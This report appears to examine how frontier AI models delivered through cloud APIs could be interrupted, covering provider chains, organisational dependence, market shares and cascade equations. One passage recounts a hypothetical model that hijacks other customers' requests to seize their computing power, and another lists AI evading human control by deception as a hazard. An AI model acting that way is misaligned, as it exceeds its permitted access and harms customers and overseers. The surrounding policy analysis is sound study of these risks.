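# Interrupting a frontier AI model that many organisations reach through cloud APIs

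## How frontier models are delivered through cloud APIs, and what it means to interrupt one

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at a given time. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Most organisations that use such a model never hold a copy of it. Instead, their software sends requests to the model over the internet and receives its answers through an interface called a model API. The developer, the company that trained the model, keeps it in its own data centres or those of a cloud company and charges for use. A hospital or a tax office can therefore rely on a model that it does not own and may not know by name.

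The same arrangement lets a handful of companies, and the governments that can give them orders, switch a model off for everyone at once. How that would work depends on each company's role in delivering the model.

### One request, from a hospital to the weights

A hospital might buy its scheduling software from a specialist vendor. When a patient writes in to move an appointment, the software has to turn a rambling message into a new slot. The vendor has not trained a model to do this, so, as is common, its server sends a request to an endpoint, the network address where a model can be reached. The request contains the patient's message, some instructions, the name of the model and a limit on the length of the answer.

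Suppose the vendor buys Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock service runs other companies' models. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, the request goes to an address that names an AWS region, a cluster of data centres in one part of the world, and carries a credential tied to the customer's account. AWS controls which models that credential can call and how much text the account can send. The default limit is two million input tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. The request then reaches a server loaded with the model's weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training that are, for practical purposes, the model. The server computes an answer token by token, AWS returns it to the vendor, and the vendor's software shows a proposed slot on the hospital's screen.

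So the hospital deals with the vendor, the vendor with AWS, and AWS with Anthropic. The hospital and the vendor are both downstream organisations, because both use the model in their work, but only the vendor appears in AWS's accounts. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on how developers should respond to dangerous models already in use, notes that paying customers are easier to identify than the users of the products those customers build. Anyone who wanted a list of the hospitals that depend on a given endpoint would have to ask the vendors.

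AWS is the host cloud here, meaning a cloud company that runs the model on its own platform and resells access to it. Who runs the servers affects who can stop them, and this varies between clouds. On Bedrock, Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that produce the answers. Google also operates one version of the service itself, but Google Cloud sells a second version that Anthropic manages. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a service that Anthropic always operates, on either Microsoft's hardware or its own. Tech Wire Asia (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reports that Anthropic is also the seller there, although the charge appears on the customer's Microsoft bill, so "host cloud" fits Microsoft only loosely. The same model can therefore be shut off at several points, and Anthropic does not control all of them. To take Claude off Bedrock, for example, it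 presumably needs AWS to act.

### The model as a product

New customers can easily get access to a frontier model. Anthropic lists several Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1, as open to all Bedrock customers, and requires verification for a few, such as the Mythos models. Customers create their own credentials and start sending requests. Google Cloud says customers have no infrastructure to manage and can pay for what they use or pay a fixed fee for reserved capacity. Microsoft requires an account with an active pay-as-you-go billing method, which excludes student and free-trial accounts but almost no one with a company credit card. The developer therefore does not select most of its customers individually or know beforehand what they will build.

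The service is also much the same everywhere, with no separate national versions. Bedrock offers Claude in 27 AWS regions. Its global endpoint routes requests across all available regions, and customers who restrict requests to one region pay 10 percent more. Google charges the same premium, and Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* adds that single-region endpoints there serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. For newer models, the narrowest choice is the whole United States or the whole European Union. The vendor in the example saves money by allowing the hospital's request to be processed in any available region. Some limits remain. For example, Microsoft warns that Anthropic's own policy on supported regions may apply.

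A frontier model comes in named versions, and each request specifies one. For some models the name includes the date of a snapshot. The identifier of Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, ends in a date in October 2025. A vendor that builds on the model tests its instructions against a particular version, and its software keeps requesting that version until somebody edits the name. This keeps the product's behaviour steady. However, a stop can remove that version alone, and the vendor's requests will then fail even though other versions are still running.

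Resale through AWS lets a vendor that already rents servers there add a frontier model without opening an account with the company that made it. AWS's *Claude Sonnet 5* describes the model as a third-party product offered and billed through AWS Marketplace, with the charges on the customer's AWS bill.

### What counts as an interruption

An interruption is a deliberate stop or restriction of a model already in service, whoever orders it. Interruptions range from blocking one user to a full shutdown, and O'Brien and colleagues call the whole range "deployment corrections". Several other events can look the same to the hospital, whose software sends a request and gets no answer.

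An outage is the most familiar of these. The model accidentally becomes unavailable, for example because a cooling system fails or an engineer ships a bad update. Everybody involved wants it back quickly, and many service contracts guarantee a minimum share of time in operation. After an interruption, the model should not be rushed back into service. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for returning a model to service once it has proved capable of catastrophic failure. They advise developers to write exceptions into their contracts so that an uptime guarantee does not push a company into switching a dangerous model back on. An interruption also has no natural end, so it may outlast a customer's preparations for an outage, which cover only hours or days.

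Developers and host clouds also retire old versions. Retirement deliberately removes a model that people are using, but on a date announced in advance. Google sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it operates, and these can differ from Anthropic's, so a version may disappear from one platform while it is still available on another. AWS tells customers to plan for such events before they rely on some of its routing options. Retirement differs from interruption mostly in the notice customers get. If a developer moved a retirement from next spring to tonight because of something it had found in the model, that would be an interruption, even if the developer still called it a retirement.

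In a commercial cut-off, a supplier ends one customer's access for business reasons, such as an unpaid bill or a new rivalry, while everyone else can still use the model. Using the same control to block an account whose owner was trying to design a pathogen would be an interruption, because the supplier would be responding to a hazard. The distinction depends on the supplier's motive, so outsiders cannot always tell the two apart.

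A delayed release is easier to tell apart from an interruption, since the model is not yet in service. O'Brien and colleagues cite public statements by staff at leading companies that they had held back models to carry out safety evaluations. Delay costs the developer revenue and makes would-be customers wait, but it does not break any scheduling software, because nobody has built any on that model yet.

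### Who might stop a model, and for what

The developer is the obvious party to interrupt a model, and developers have done so before. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours of increasingly toxic output. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific text, in 2022 after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues use the two cases to show that there is precedent for withdrawing a model. But the cases are weak evidence about frontier models sold to businesses because, as O'Brien and colleagues concede, both systems were withdrawn before anyone had come to depend on them.

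The cloud company hosting a model can also restrict access to it. AWS sets the criteria for access to each Claude model on Bedrock. O'Brien and colleagues expect that cloud companies may share the developer's ability to remove a model altogether, depending on their legal and technical arrangements with the developer, but that only the developer can remove a particular feature and leave the rest working.

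*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the early statement of why a government would want the power to interrupt a general-purpose model. The white paper has 24 authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not every author endorses every claim. It describes three problems. The first is the unexpected capabilities problem: dangerous abilities can appear without warning during training, or after release when users fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), connect it to tools or find a better way of phrasing requests. Nobody can test for everything beforehand. The second is the deployment safety problem: a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but determined users keep finding ways around the refusals, and the same ability often serves good and bad ends. The third is the proliferation problem,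 which makes the other two worse because others may copy, steal or reproduce the model.

They conclude from this that rules for particular sectors are not enough. A health regulator can supervise how hospitals use a model, but not someone who uses it to build a weapon, and nobody can identify that person in advance. A government therefore needs some control over the model itself, throughout its life. They suggest a supervisory authority that could impose fines, revoke a licence where the law required one and, in egregious cases, deny a developer access to the market. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and they warn that premature rules could become entrenched while few people understood the technology. They judge that the models in service in 2023 did not appear to have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, and their argument concerns the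 next generations.

The government that interrupts a model may be foreign to the provider or to its users. In 2023 OpenAI, an American company, blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy after the Italian data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. The US order of June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline worldwide, including for customers in countries that had no part in the decision.

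Anderljung and colleagues list several hazards: help for non-experts in making biological or chemical weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, persuasive disinformation aimed at individuals, and models that evade human control by deception. O'Brien and colleagues add failures inside critical infrastructure. They also imagine a case of a model evading control by deception, in which a model with internet access is told to develop an antiviral drug. It breaks into the stream of requests from other customers and substitutes its own, so that it can use their computing power. Customers notice that a growing share of answers has nothing to do with their questions. Blocking one bad customer would not be enough, because the fault lies in the model itself. A government may also want to stop a model over much less serious hazards, as the Italian case shows, and these are probably more frequent.

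### Why it looks easy

Closing an endpoint is simpler than most product recalls because customers never received the model. They received only its answers, from a machine that someone else controls, so there is no copy to recover from them. Both 2023 papers build on this. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers keep the legal and technical ability to roll back a released model at short notice, for example by not publishing its weights until doing so appears sufficiently safe. O'Brien and colleagues limit their whole scheme to models behind an interface, because the restrictions they describe are largely unenforceable once the weights are public.

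A model is much harder to interrupt once its weights have been published than when it is available only through an API. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it offered to researchers on application. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model, and no authority could recall the copies. A government still has some options, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, which mostly belongs to cloud companies. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a company can shut down a copy it hosts, though someone can still run the model elsewhere.

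Closing an API endpoint may delay access to a capability rather than remove it, because a thief may take the weights and other developers may catch up. Anderljung and colleagues observed that other developers commonly matched or bettered newly announced results within one to two years. Developers also share control of a model with host clouds when those clouds run the servers. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to require any partner with access to the weights to comply with their decisions to restrict a model. Despite these complications, a few companies can end nearly all legitimate use of a given frontier model in an afternoon, whether they choose to or have to.

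Closing a model's endpoint also ends its legitimate uses. The endpoint that serves someone working on a pathogen also serves a vendor and, through the vendor, a hospital. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' applications, which in some industries could lead to deaths, and that reluctance to restrict a model will grow as more users adopt it for more sensitive work. Anderljung and colleagues advise in a footnote against building on a model where a sudden rollback would be dangerous, unless robust measures are in place to prevent that failure. This is sensible advice, but it isn't binding, and a vendor with a company credit card can sign up in ten minutes without following it. If enough vendors do, a regulator may find that a shutdown is technically easy but would do too much harm. Whether the prospect of disruption actually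 keeps regulators from acting needs to be tested.

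## How API integration makes organisations dependent on one model

If the vendor of a hospital's scheduling software loses access to its AI model on a Friday evening, the hospital might hardly notice, or its staff might spend the weekend phoning patients. The number of requests the software normally sends to the model is a poor guide to how serious the disruption would be. *The state of enterprise AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that more than a million businesses were using OpenAI's tools in 2025, and that the average organisation's consumption of reasoning tokens (text a model generates while working towards an answer) through the API had grown 320-fold in a year. These figures measure how much organisations use the models, but not how easily they could switch to another.

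Someone deciding whether to interrupt a model also needs to know how dependent each organisation is on it and how critical the lost output would be. Dependence is the share of an organisation's output that is lost when the model is unavailable and no substitute is ready. Criticality is the harm that follows from losing that output. Neither corresponds very closely to how much the organisation uses the model.

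### Use, dependence and criticality

Some doctors use a model to write up their consultations. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a market report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), estimates that clinicians spend about one hour on documentation for every five hours of care, and that some writing tools cut this by more than half. If a tool saves a doctor exactly half an hour, five hours of care take five and a half hours of work with it and six without it. Losing the tool would then reduce the care she can give in the same time by about 8 percent. She uses the model in every consultation but depends on it only a little, and in most clinics losing it would mean late notes and a longer day.

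A coding agent, a model that receives a goal, plans the steps and uses tools to write and test software, is harder to classify because a team's dependence on it comes from the schedule. Tully and colleagues found that half of developers use AI coding tools every day and that teams report working at least 15 percent faster. A team that has built a 15 percent gain into its schedule loses about 13 percent of its planned output when the agent stops, so a fortnight's interruption puts it a little over a day behind. If a manager has promised customers a release on the assumption that the agent will do half the work, a team with the same people and the same bill loses half its planned output until it finds a substitute. The criticality depends on what the code is for. A late security fix might harm people in a way that a late photo filter would not.

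Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, describes a more serious, hypothetical case. The operator of a country's interbank retail payment system buys access to a frontier model through a managed cloud endpoint, in a region run by a foreign company. The model sorts disputed transactions, drafts investigation notes and can call a few internal tools, such as those for looking up or escalating a case. Suppose a thousand disputes arrive each day and the remaining staff can handle two hundred without the model. The operator then depends on the model for 80 percent of disputes, and without it the backlog grows by eight hundred cases a day.

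The model handles only disputes, so payments still go through during an interruption and the first hour harms almost nobody. By the second week, many people are waiting for money that a thief may have taken. How critical the model is therefore depends on how long it stays off, which nobody may know when an interruption begins. Lim ranks four kinds of harm in this deployment, from one wrongly held payment up to a disturbance of settlement between banks, but all four come from the model doing something wrong. An operator that has assessed its model only in this way may have no estimate of the harm its absence would cause.

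### What makes a model slow to replace

In principle a vendor can change models by editing the name in its requests. In practice that is the easy part.

Vendors write their prompts, the standing instructions sent with each request, by trial and error against a particular model. The scheduling software might need a reply containing only a date and a time, and after a few weeks its vendor finds wording that reliably gets this from Claude. Another model given the same wording might add a friendly sentence before the date, causing the code that reads the answer to fail. Putting the month before the day would be worse, because the code would keep running and book the wrong appointment. The vendor's tests are also tuned to the old model. They typically consist of past messages with approved answers, many added after the old model made a particular mistake, so they may well miss mistakes that only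 the new model makes.

Tool calling adds to this dependence. A model cannot search a calendar itself, so it returns a structured message requesting the search, which the vendor's software runs before sending back the result. Developers format these messages differently. One API might return the search terms as a single string of text and another as separate fields. Gateway software can translate between the formats, but it doesn't remove differences in behaviour, such as whether a model checks the calendar before proposing a slot or does so only if told to. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) uses a public leaderboard for tool calling as a key way of telling models apart, which suggests that models do differ in reliability.

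Some customers also use fine-tuning, in which the developer or host cloud trains a variant of the model on a few thousand of the customer's examples of good answers and runs it on its own machines. The customer keeps the examples, but the adjustments made in training would not work on a different model. An interruption that removes the underlying model will normally remove the variant too. The customer then has to repeat the training on another company's model, if that company offers fine-tuning, and test the result again.

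Interrupting a model can leave the work of long-running agents unfinished. The length of task that agents can complete without human intervention is doubling about every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers might cover such agents. An agent two days into moving a company's records to a new database has a plan, a set of notes and a list of finished steps. Its replacement must work from whatever survives, and some of that may be in a form that only the original provider's API accepts. If the list is incomplete, the new agent may repeat a step, which is harmless if the step is a search but not if it is issuing a refund. Starting again may be safer, but the two days of work would be lost.

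In a regulated firm, approving a replacement model can take longer than the engineering work. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, says such a firm needs supplier and cyber onboarding, a security assessment, checks on the provider, data-handling agreements and access controls before it can test a model internally. Many models are available only from providers the firm has no commercial relationship with. A bank that starts looking for a substitute on the day of an interruption therefore cannot test candidates immediately. Any fallback also needs its own operational, security, legal and risk review. Hudson gives no durations, but a bank rarely signs a new supplier within days, which is often all a vendor needs to adjust a prompt.

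People can take the work back only if they still know how to do it. The doctor remembers how to write a note, but the payments operator may have more difficulty. After two years, its experienced dispute officers may have moved to other jobs, and the newer ones may have learnt to check the model's drafts without ever handling a whole case themselves. Hiring and training replacements takes months. This loss of skill is hard to measure and surely varies from task to task.

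Switching to a sibling model from the same provider avoids much of this, because the contract is already in place, the tool-calling format is usually the same, and the security team already knows the supplier. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider maintains several model families, which tend to fail in different ways. If an interruption covers only one version, a well-organised vendor might be back in service the same afternoon. A sibling doesn't help if the interruption covers everything the provider sells, or if both models share the fault that caused it.

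Firms do sometimes change providers by choice. A 2024 Menlo Ventures report, quoted by Willison (2024), describes enterprises moving from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and puts OpenAI's share of the enterprise market at 34 percent, down from 50. A provider's share can fall without any customer leaving, so the drop alone doesn't show that replacement is easy. heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports later Menlo figures, in which companies' spending on language models grew from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025 and OpenAI's share was 25 percent. If these are shares of spending, OpenAI's enterprise income rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion while its share fell. Much of the movement could be new work going to a different provider while old work stayed where it was. The firms that did switch also chose their own date and could keep the old model running until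 the new one passed its tests, neither of which is possible in an interruption.

### Putting a number on replaceability

Hudson offers a way to calculate how much performance a firm would lose by switching models. It uses published results for 288 models on 452 benchmarks, or standard tests, as of June 2026. Hudson treats each benchmark as a series of matches between pairs of models, in which the higher score wins, and rates the models from these matches as chess players are rated. This avoids averaging raw scores, which would mean little because some benchmarks are much harder than others.

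Before a match, a model with rating R facing an opponent with rating S has an expected result of 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)). Afterwards its rating changes by K × (actual result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. K is 32 multiplied by the benchmark's weight, and the weight is itself a product:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination measures how far apart the top ten recent models are on the benchmark. Coverage is the share of recent models that have a score on it, and recency reflects how new those models are. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, so a benchmark that scores low on any of them gets little weight. In Hudson's example, a benchmark with factors of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 has a weight of only 0.054. If a model rated 100 points above its opponent wins, its expected result was 0.64, so it gains about 11.5 points on a benchmark with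 full weight and about 0.6 on this one.

Hudson runs all the matches twenty times, by which point the ratings have almost stopped changing, then rescales the ratings so that the average model scores 50 and 10 points equal one standard deviation. Hudson does this separately for each kind of work the benchmarks cover, such as processing information or working with computers. A model's score for a banking domain, such as payments or customer management, is its average score across the kinds of work that domain involves. These domain scores form the model's capability profile.

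To specify a fallback, a firm looks up its current model's score in the relevant domain and finds the highest-scoring model from a different provider. The gap between the two scores is the performance lost in failover, when requests move from an unavailable model to its fallback. If the payments operator's model scored 70, a substitute at 68 would score 2 points lower, and one at 60 would score 10 points lower, a full standard deviation. The firm can decide in advance how large a gap it will accept. If no other provider's model reaches the level a task requires, the firm can put that in its risk report before anything goes wrong.

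Large score gaps in this system are more reliable than small ones. Scores for established models typically drift by up to 2 points when new data comes in, so a 2-point gap may disappear at the next calculation. The method records who won each match but not the margin. Many of the underlying results come from the companies that built the models. The payments score covers only one kind of work, processing information, so it reflects dispute triage only very generally. An average can also hide a serious weakness in one part of the job. Hudson acknowledges these limits and recommends using the scores to draw up a shortlist, which the firm should then test on its own tasks.

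The performance gap measures how well a substitute would do once it was running, but doesn't include the work needed to get it running. During an interruption, a model 10 points behind that the bank has already approved and tested is more useful than one 2 points behind from a company the bank has never dealt with.

### Dependence that an organisation does not know about

A firm can plan a fallback only for models it knows it uses. Tully and colleagues estimate that companies now buy 76 percent of their AI applications ready-made, up from 53 percent in 2024. The seller of a ready-made application usually chooses the model, so the buyer may not know which one it depends on.

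The chain can be longer. The hospital's scheduling vendor might have no contract with any AI company, but pay a small firm to translate patients' messages, and that firm might send each message to Claude. If Claude goes down, patients who write in Polish stop getting appointments. The vendor learns that it depends on Claude only after the hospital calls. This can happen without anyone concealing anything, because each company knew its own supplier and had no particular reason to ask who supplied that company.

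Hidden dependence can also undermine a backup. A hospital might keep a second scheduling product from a different vendor in reserve, but if both vendors build on the same model, both products will fail when that model is interrupted. The hospital can find this out only by asking the vendors. Some products are designed to move between models. Tully and colleagues credit part of the success of Cursor, a coding tool, to letting developers use new models from other companies as soon as they launched. That flexibility may protect customers in an interruption, but it also means that a list of the models suppliers use may be out of date within months.

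Organisations themselves may not know how much they depend on a model. Employees buy AI tools for work with their own credit cards. Tully and colleagues estimate that, with such purchases included, close to 40 percent of spending on AI applications begins with individual users. Their estimate of total spending omits AI features that software companies have added to existing products. An accounts department may start relying on a model after a routine software update, without anyone having decided to buy AI.

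Trout and colleagues describe a related danger at the application level, where many firms depend on the same few developers. They cite a flaw that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed customer data. Each firm could have chosen its supplier sensibly and still shared this weakness with the others. Hidden links between firms also make it hard to predict who will be affected when losses spread.

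### How concentrated the market is

In the most quoted estimate, three companies hold 88 percent of the enterprise market for model APIs. Tully and colleagues published it in December 2025, giving Anthropic 40 percent, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. They asked about 500 decision-makers at US companies what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, weighted the answers by each company's usage, and compared the results with published financial figures. The 88 percent is therefore an approximate share of spending, not a count of organisations. It also covers every model the three companies sell, so it overstates what would stop if one version went offline.

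TechBriefly (2025) reports that Menlo Ventures has invested substantially in Anthropic over several funding rounds, which is a reason for caution about a ranking that puts Anthropic first. There is less reason to doubt the combined total, since Menlo gains little from showing that three companies dominate rather than four. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) had already put Anthropic ahead, with a combined share of 77 percent for the three. That survey had only 150 respondents, so the apparent rise to 88 percent within a few months may partly reflect the change in sample.

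Langfuse (2025), whose software records the calls that applications make to models, published figures from its customers for September 2025. The figures are roughly consistent on concentration but differ sharply on who leads.

| Estimate | What it draws on | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Survey of 150 technical decision-makers | 32% | 25% | 20% | 77% |
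| Langfuse, September 2025 | Activity of over 20,000 organisations on its cloud service | 7.3% | 55.3% | 13.1% | 75.7% |
| Tully and colleagues, December 2025 | Survey of about 500 US decision-makers, weighted towards spending | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% |

Part of the difference probably comes from what each source counts. A company that runs an expensive model on long coding tasks may spend a great deal on relatively few calls, and Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has 54 percent of the coding market. Langfuse's data also covers only firms that chose its product. Its total for the three companies may be slightly low because it puts less common models from every provider under "Other". Together, the figures make it fairly safe to say that the three companies supplied at least three quarters of this market in 2025, but Anthropic's own share, which is the number that matters for an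 interruption of Claude, remains very uncertain.

Trout and colleagues write that over 80 percent of deployments in 2026 depend on three providers, but this figure is best treated as a restatement of the 2025 estimate, not as independent confirmation. Their source is Menlo's December report, to which they add, in one place, a 2025 index of AI agents. They also present a share of spending as a share of deployments, although one large software company can easily spend as much as a thousand small ones. Later in their own report, they list the percentage of deployed agents that rely on the same three providers among the things that nobody systematically tracks.

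### How many firms have a live backup

Concentration would matter less if most products could switch providers automatically. Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep "hot backups" with different providers, so a failure at one provider would not take down every product at once. A hot backup is a fallback that is already running or can take over immediately.

The report cites nothing for this claim, although it gives references for the claims around it. Its authors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, who may know from experience what developers do, but the report does not commit every author to every claim. Other passages weigh against the claim. They describe automatic rerouting between providers as optional for developers, and say that existing failover arrangements are mainly for managing load within single organisations. They also note that insurers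 currently exclude large outages at frontier model providers from cover, which suggests that underwriters are not confident that most products would keep working.

The claim may also confuse using several model providers with having a backup. Many companies have accounts with more than one provider because they use different models for different tasks, such as coding and customer service. For one model to replace another, the company needs prompts written for the replacement, tests it has passed, approval to send it the same data, and enough capacity. An account with a low default request limit could fail within minutes of taking on the company's normal traffic. A survey that treated using more than one provider as protection would count all of these companies as protected, even those without a working backup.

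Any estimate of the damage depends heavily on the missing number, the share of applications with a working backup. Suppose that every Claude model stopped, and that backups were spread evenly across spending or activity. Tully and colleagues' estimate of Anthropic's share implies that 4 percent of the enterprise market would be left without a model if nine in ten applications had a working backup, and 32 percent if only two in ten did. Langfuse's figures imply a range of 0.7 to 6 percent. Uncertainty about backups changes the estimate eightfold, more than the disagreement over Anthropic's share does.

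## How the loss of one model spreads to other organisations

Market shares give a rough idea of how much work would be directly interrupted if an endpoint closed, but they omit indirect effects. A clinic that has never bought any AI could be affected because its bank relies on a vendor that uses Claude. Service for OpenAI's customers could also slow down if a large part of Claude's traffic moved to OpenAI's servers within an hour. A regulator estimating the harm from an interruption needs some idea of both of these effects.

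### Four kinds of spread

If Claude stops answering at noon on a Monday, a scheduling vendor, a law firm and a tax office that are using it all lose a tool. This is common-mode loss, in which many organisations fail at once because each uses the same model directly, without any of them harming the others.

By Thursday the tax office is behind with its refunds, and a builder who was counting on one can't pay for timber. The builder doesn't use Claude, but the outage reaches him through a supply cascade, in which one organisation's failure cuts off something another needs.

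Meanwhile the law firm has switched to GPT, and so have thousands of other customers. OpenAI's servers reach capacity, and an insurer that has used GPT for two years starts getting errors. In an overload cascade like this, displaced requests overload the substitutes, and software that automatically repeats every failed request adds to the load.

In a correlated error, the shared model keeps running but makes the same mistake for every organisation that uses it. If an update made Claude misread dates, the vendor would book the wrong appointments and the law firm would miss deadlines in the same week. An interruption can cause common-mode loss and both kinds of cascade, but it can't cause correlated error in the model it stops. A regulator may well order an interruption to end such an error.

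Legal writing on systemic risk often groups lost service with wrong answers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classifies such risks partly by how many models are involved. Its single-model category covers any failure of a model that underpins hundreds of applications, such as a language model whose biased answers distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. It helps to separate the two concerns when deciding whether to stop a model, because biased answers are a reason to stop it, while the hundreds of applications that depend on it are a reason to hesitate. The multi-model category covers different models that fail in the same way because their developers trained them on similar data. A customer who switches to another provider's model as a fallback may therefore encounter the same fault.

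Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, define a cascade broadly enough to include wrong decisions as well as lost service. In their example, an assistant at an electricity grid operator draws on a document that an attacker has altered and recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts it, and other tools then reuse the bad information. Here the harm spreads because the assistant is available. They also warn that shared AI models and software create links that don't appear in models of physical connections. An engineer who knows every cable between a power station and a waterworks could still miss that both use the same AI model.

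### How a loss travels down a supply chain

A simple equation is enough to follow a supply cascade from one organisation to the next:

L_i = (1 − f_i) × min(1, d_i + Σ w_ij × L_j)

L_i is the share of its output that organisation i loses, and d_i is its direct dependence on the stopped model. The weight w_ij is the share of output that organisation i would lose if supplier j stopped completely, and the sum runs over all of organisation i's suppliers. A fallback covers a share f_i of the loss. The "min" is there because an organisation cannot lose more than all its output.

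For example, a software vendor with a direct dependence of 0.8 and a fallback that covers half the loss would lose 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of its output. A bank uses the model directly for a tenth of its work, but would lose half its output if the vendor stopped completely. With no fallback, the bank loses 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 of its output, and two thirds of that loss comes through the vendor. A clinic doesn't use the model at all, but a fifth of its work depends on the bank, perhaps because the bank handles its insurance payments. The clinic loses 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 of its output.

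The loss shrinks as it moves away from the model, from 40 percent to 30 to 6, but the number of organisations affected can grow. If the bank serves 300 such clinics, together they lose as much as if 18 of them had closed for the week, although each loses only 6 percent.

The vendor's fallback protects everyone who depends on the vendor. If it covered 90 percent of the loss instead of half, the vendor would lose 0.08, the bank 0.14 and the clinic 0.028. The bank's and the clinic's losses would fall by more than half without either doing anything. The vendor gets no credit for the clinic's benefit and probably doesn't know the clinic exists, so it is likely to buy less protection than its customers and their customers would want.

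Dependence can also be circular. If the vendor loses 0.3 of its output when the bank stops completely, the vendor's loss rises from 0.40 to about 0.45, and the bank's from 0.30 to about 0.32. Each round adds less than the one before, so the losses in this example settle quickly. They would settle at a much higher level if the weights were close to one and nobody had a fallback.

Engineers have used equations of this kind for infrastructure since 2001, when Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang adapted the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output model, which describes how much each industry buys from every other. Haimes and Jiang replaced purchases with inoperability, the fraction of a system's normal function that it can't perform. They set each system's inoperability equal to the outside shock plus a weighted sum of the other systems' inoperability. The equation above adds a fallback and a ceiling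 to theirs. Later users of Haimes and Jiang's approach could estimate many of the weights from national accounts, which record, for example, what the steel industry buys from the power industry. No such accounts exist for who uses which AI model through whom, so the weights in the example are invented.

The equation also doesn't capture how sharply harm can rise as losses grow. A hospital that loses 5 percent of its laboratory capacity may postpone a few routine tests, whereas one that loses 40 percent may have to cancel operations, which is more than eight times as bad. The equation also omits time, although a loss that is harmless on the first day may be serious by the second week. Finally, it assumes that each organisation's fallback is independent of everyone else's, which is reasonable when one vendor has an outage but not when thousands of organisations need the same substitute.

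### Why a larger number of users does not average out the risk

Many small risks are usually safer when combined. An insurer that covers 10,000 houses can predict its losses better than one that covers ten, because the houses don't all burn down at once. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that combining risks no longer gives this protection when many agents share one model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but their monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views.

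They give each agent two sources of harm. One is its own bad luck, which is independent of the other agents' and averages μ. The other is a shared shock of size M, which hits every agent at once with probability p. They then look at the expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent. If τ is the share of cases left out (0.95 in this example) and p is no larger than 1 − τ, the expected shortfall per agent approaches a fixed value as the number of agents grows:

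expected shortfall → M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

Suppose a shared shock has a 1 percent chance of happening and causes a loss of 100, on top of ordinary losses of 2. The average loss is then 3. In the worst 5 percent of cases, the shock happens one time in five, so the average loss is 20 + 2 = 22. This worst-case average stays near 22 whether there are a thousand agents or a million, whereas without the shared shock it would fall to 2 as the number of agents grew.

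Nagaraj and Lee write about agents that do damage because of a common fault, but their proof also applies to organisations that lose a service, because it requires only a shock that arrives everywhere at once. In a later chapter, they apply it to a bad software update. For an interruption, p is the chance that the model stops and M is the loss this causes. A tested fallback on another company's model lowers M, but a second account with the same provider does not change it.

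A second theorem covers problems that spread between agents. Each agent has links to c others on average, and a compromised agent passes the problem along each link with probability q. If c × q is below 1, an outbreak from a single agent dies out after reaching a few others. If c × q is above 1, the outbreak may reach a large share S of the fleet, given by S = 1 − e^(−c × q × S). With three links per agent and a 50 percent chance of transmission, c × q is 1.5 and S is about 58 percent. Cutting the chance of transmission to 30 percent lowers c × q to 0.9, which prevents large outbreaks.

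The theorem also covers dividing the fleet into isolated segments. Four equal segments would limit the 58 percent outbreak to about 15 percent of the fleet, because it couldn't leave the segment where it began. Nagaraj and Lee point out that this protection fails if an attacker starts outbreaks in several segments at once. An interruption does this without an attacker, since it begins on the same afternoon in every segment that uses the model. Separating banks from one another therefore protects them little if they all use Claude. The contagion theorem also fits an interruption less well because it treats infection as all-or-nothing, while lost service usually passes on in part, as in the supply-chain equation.

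All the numbers in the monograph are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee call them "existence proofs of structure" and name measurement as the main unsolved problem. Within their assumptions, they establish that a shared exposure sets a floor under the worst losses, but not how high that floor is for any real group of organisations. Their strongest conclusion, that only prevention can help, concerns irreversible harm. Much of the harm from an interruption can be reversed, as when a tax office pays a refund late, so quick recovery is still valuable.

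### When displaced requests swamp the substitutes

Suppose three providers carry 40, 35 and 25 units of traffic, and each is using 80 percent of its capacity. The second provider then has 8.75 units to spare and the third has 6.25, for a total of 15. If the first provider goes offline, the other two will exceed their capacity once more than 15 of its 40 units, or 37.5 percent, move to them. This assumes the traffic splits in proportion to their spare capacity. If it all went to the third provider, that provider would be full after taking just under 16 percent of the first provider's traffic.

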